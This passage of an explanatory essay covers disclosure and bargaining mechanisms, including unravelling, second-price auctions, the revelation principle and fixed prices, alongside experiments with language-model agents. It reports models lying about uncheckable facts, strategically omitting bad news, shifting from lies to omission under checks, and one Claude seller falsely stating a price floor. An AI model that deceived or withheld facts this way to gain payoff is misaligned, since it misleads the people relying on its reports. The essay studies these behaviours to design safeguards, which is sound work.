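|---|---|---|
| None | \$100 | Sellers of \$150 bicycles |
| Sellers of \$150 bicycles | \$75 | Sellers of \$100 bicycles |
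| Sellers of \$150 and \$100 bicycles | \$50 | Nobody |

Buyers therefore assume that a seller who doesn't show a report has a \$50 bicycle, so the seller of a \$50 bicycle gets \$50 whether or not it shows the report. Economists call this process unravelling. If sellers could only make claims without proof, all of them would claim to have a \$150 bicycle, and buyers would pay \$100 whatever the seller said.

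The same reasoning works against vague truths. In Grossman's example, a seller says that a box contains at least six apples. A careful buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The reasoning also works against some palters. The bicycle buyer truthfully said that a nearby shop listed the model at 80, but didn't say that the shop had one in stock. A seller who could check such claims would notice the omission and assume that the shop had none.

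Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data, but pointed out that the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. Suppose only half of the bicycle sellers have a report, whatever the quality of their bicycles. A seller who shows no report may now simply not have one. Sellers with a report of \$100 or \$150 still show it, and the remaining bicycles are worth \$87.50 on average. A seller with a \$50 report can therefore withhold it and collect \$37.50 more than the bicycle is worth.

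Costly evidence has a similar effect. If every seller can buy a report for \$30, only those with the best bicycles do. A seller with a \$100 bicycle would keep \$70 after paying for the report but gets \$75 by staying silent. Milgrom also showed that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then knows that the other facts are no better, but not how bad they are.

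Unravelling also requires a sceptical buyer. A buyer who infers nothing from a missing report will pay \$100 for a \$50 bicycle. Rules that make evidence available therefore stop false statements about the facts they cover, regardless of the listener, but they stop misleading silence only if the listener draws the right conclusion from it.

### Language models with a few checks to spend

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how language models behave when a receiver can check some claims but not others. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and gains if the receiver judges some of them too favourably. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's reward, and the sender receives a penalty if a check exposes a lie.

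The table gives results for five models as senders in the games with 12 facts. The first three columns weight each fact by its importance to the sender, and zero means the sender did not leave out or distort any facts.

| Sender | Left out | Distortion of checkable facts | Distortion of uncheckable facts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
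| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Lying gave no clear advantage under these rules. GPT-5-mini distorted the facts much less than Grok and earned the same. GPT-4.1-mini did not lie at all and still earned more than Gemini, although it left out half of what mattered. The models also differ in how well they write and plan, so the comparison cannot show how much lying itself affected earnings.

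To test the effect of checking itself, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok send messages to GPT-5-mini under two other sets of rules. When they removed all checks and costs, Grok's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped lying but mentioned only the favourable facts. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. The test covered only one pair of models, but a sender that maximizes its payoff would be expected to shift from lying to omission in this way.

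The receivers were not always sceptical enough to discourage omission. In the games with 24 facts, every sender left out at least half of the facts that mattered to it, yet Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, as receivers, assumed that the missing facts were about average. A sender that chooses what to leave out will tend to leave out bad news, though some generosity makes sense because a sender may stay silent just to avoid the cost of a claim.

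### Auctions that reward honest bids

An agent usually has no document that proves the most it would pay, so evidence is little help with reservation prices. But the rules can make it pointless to misstate them. The best-known example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an item is worth 70 to a bidder, the bidder's profit depends on its own bid and the highest rival bid as follows.

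| Its bid | Highest rival bid is 50 | Highest rival bid is 65 | Highest rival bid is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 (honest) | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 5 | −10 |

When a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, bidding its true value is never worse than any other bid, whatever its rivals do. A lower bid risks losing an item that the bidder could have bought at a profit, and a higher bid risks winning at a loss. If the winner paid its own bid, an honest bidder would never make a profit, so every bidder would understate its value.

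The auction removes the bidders' reason to lie but not the auctioneer's. An auctioneer who sees a top bid of 70 could invent a rival bid of 69 to raise the price. Bidders who suspect this will stop bidding honestly, so the auction needs a safeguard against fake bids, such as publishing all bids afterwards in a form bidders can verify.

The revelation principle extends this idea to all bargaining games. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain it with a broker who asks the buyer and seller for their true values in confidence. The broker works out what each would have done in equilibrium in the original game, then carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different value, which is impossible in equilibrium. So for every equilibrium of a bargaining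 game, there is a version of the game with the same outcome in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

### Why honest bargaining still loses some trades

The revelation principle guarantees honest reports but not a good outcome. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an item at somewhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own value. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

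One could try to achieve this by copying the second-price auction. The buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither trader's report affects the price that trader faces, so both report honestly and every worthwhile trade takes place. But if the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.9, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.9, so an outsider has to supply the missing 0.6. The subsidy averages 1/6 over all possible pairs of values, which equals the average gain from trade.

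Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if both traders are free to walk away, no rule can make honesty pay and complete every worthwhile trade with a smaller average subsidy. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail whenever the traders' values come from continuous ranges that overlap. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best rule without a subsidy produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Trade then occurs in 28% of cases, although it would be worthwhile in 50%. The traders still get 84% of the possible gains because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

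A one-round version of the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reaches this limit if the players send no messages and any trade happens at the midpoint of their offers. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller with value $v$ asks for $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v$ bids $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{12}$. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.9, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer bids 0.68, and they trade at about 0.57. If the values are 0.5 and 0.7, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer bids 0.55, so they fail to trade, although any price between 0.5 and 0.7 would have benefited both.

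An honest broker could run the same game for them, but it would have to turn down the second pair as well, even though it would know that both would gain. If the broker let such pairs trade, sellers would start overstating their values and buyers understating theirs. Private information and conflicting interests therefore cause the lost trades, and banning lies would not recover them.

The limit has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that two traders can sometimes trade efficiently if the value of a dollar to a trader depends on what the trader owns. The paper also cites several proofs that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

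### A price that leaves nothing to lie about

A much simpler rule is to fix the price in advance and let each side say yes or no. Neither side can move the price, so an honest answer is best whatever the other side does. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 0.5 keeps 75% of the possible gains, not far below the 84% that the best rule keeps. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that some fixed price always keeps at least half of the gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

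In the bargaining experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a fixed price would have allowed every pair to trade. They did not propose one, but the result follows from the price ranges they published. In their rice negotiations, the seller's reservation price was always between \$1.20 and \$2.10, and the buyer's was between \$2.10 and \$3.00. A posted price of \$2.10 would therefore be within every seller's and buyer's limit, and each side would gain 45 cents on average.

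Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit does not apply here, because the two sides' price ranges meet at \$2.10 but do not overlap. The agents already knew each other's ranges, so setting the posted price would not require any private information. A buyer could still claim to have only \$1.50 to spend, but the claim could not lower the price.

Every good in the study has such a price, because the researchers split a single price range in the middle to create the buyer's and seller's ranges. For a loaf of bread, that price is \$2.35. The Claude Opus 4.7 seller that falsely said it could not go below \$2.30 would have received \$2.35 without making any claim.

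The rule is less fair in single cases than on average. If a seller's limit were \$1.20 and a buyer's were \$2.20, the seller would gain 90 cents and the buyer 10 cents. A seller trained to extract nearly the whole surplus would prefer to keep bargaining, so a marketplace would have to impose the price. Whoever sets the price must also know the ranges. If a marketplace asked sellers about their costs in order to set next month's price, sellers would again have a reason to exaggerate them. A fixed price also doesn't stop a seller from lying about the rice itself.

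### Partners who change

Language models have played social dilemmas under several of these rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by defecting at the others' expense. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. Without any special rule, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, nearly always defected.

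Under the repetition rule, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under the reputation rule, each player met someone new every round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. A longer version of this record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The contract rule let players propose payments that depended on their moves, vote on the proposals, and accept or reject the winning proposal.

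The remaining rule was a mediator, a program that moves for any player who delegates the decision to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner has delegated then gets 3 by also delegating and at most 1 by moving for itself. When both delegate, the mediator makes both moves, so neither player has to trust the other's promise.

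The table shows how much of the possible benefit of cooperation the models achieved, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
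| New partners with a short record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| New partners with a longer record | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked even in a single encounter with a stranger, while cooperation based on past behaviour fell by about half when partners changed. In theory it did not have to fall, since Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, repetition and the longer record can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, if further rounds are likely enough. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium under each of them.

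A public record should deter cheats who move from one partner to the next, whom DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents could not deter. But a record is harder to interpret than a contract. The short record shows that a player defected last round, but not whether the player was cheating an honest partner or punishing a cheat. The longer record does show this, yet the models cooperated less when they had it. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. This suggests they had trouble using the records, and agents trained to read them might do better.

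How well contracts and mediators worked also depended on the models' abilities. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their decision to a mediator when doing so would have raised their payoff, and GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45.

The near-perfect scores after selection are encouraging, because without a special rule, selection for payoff made cooperation rarer. But the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was, and none of them learned anything new. Models trained with reinforcement learning under the same rules could find ways to exploit a contract or a mediator that none of these six used.
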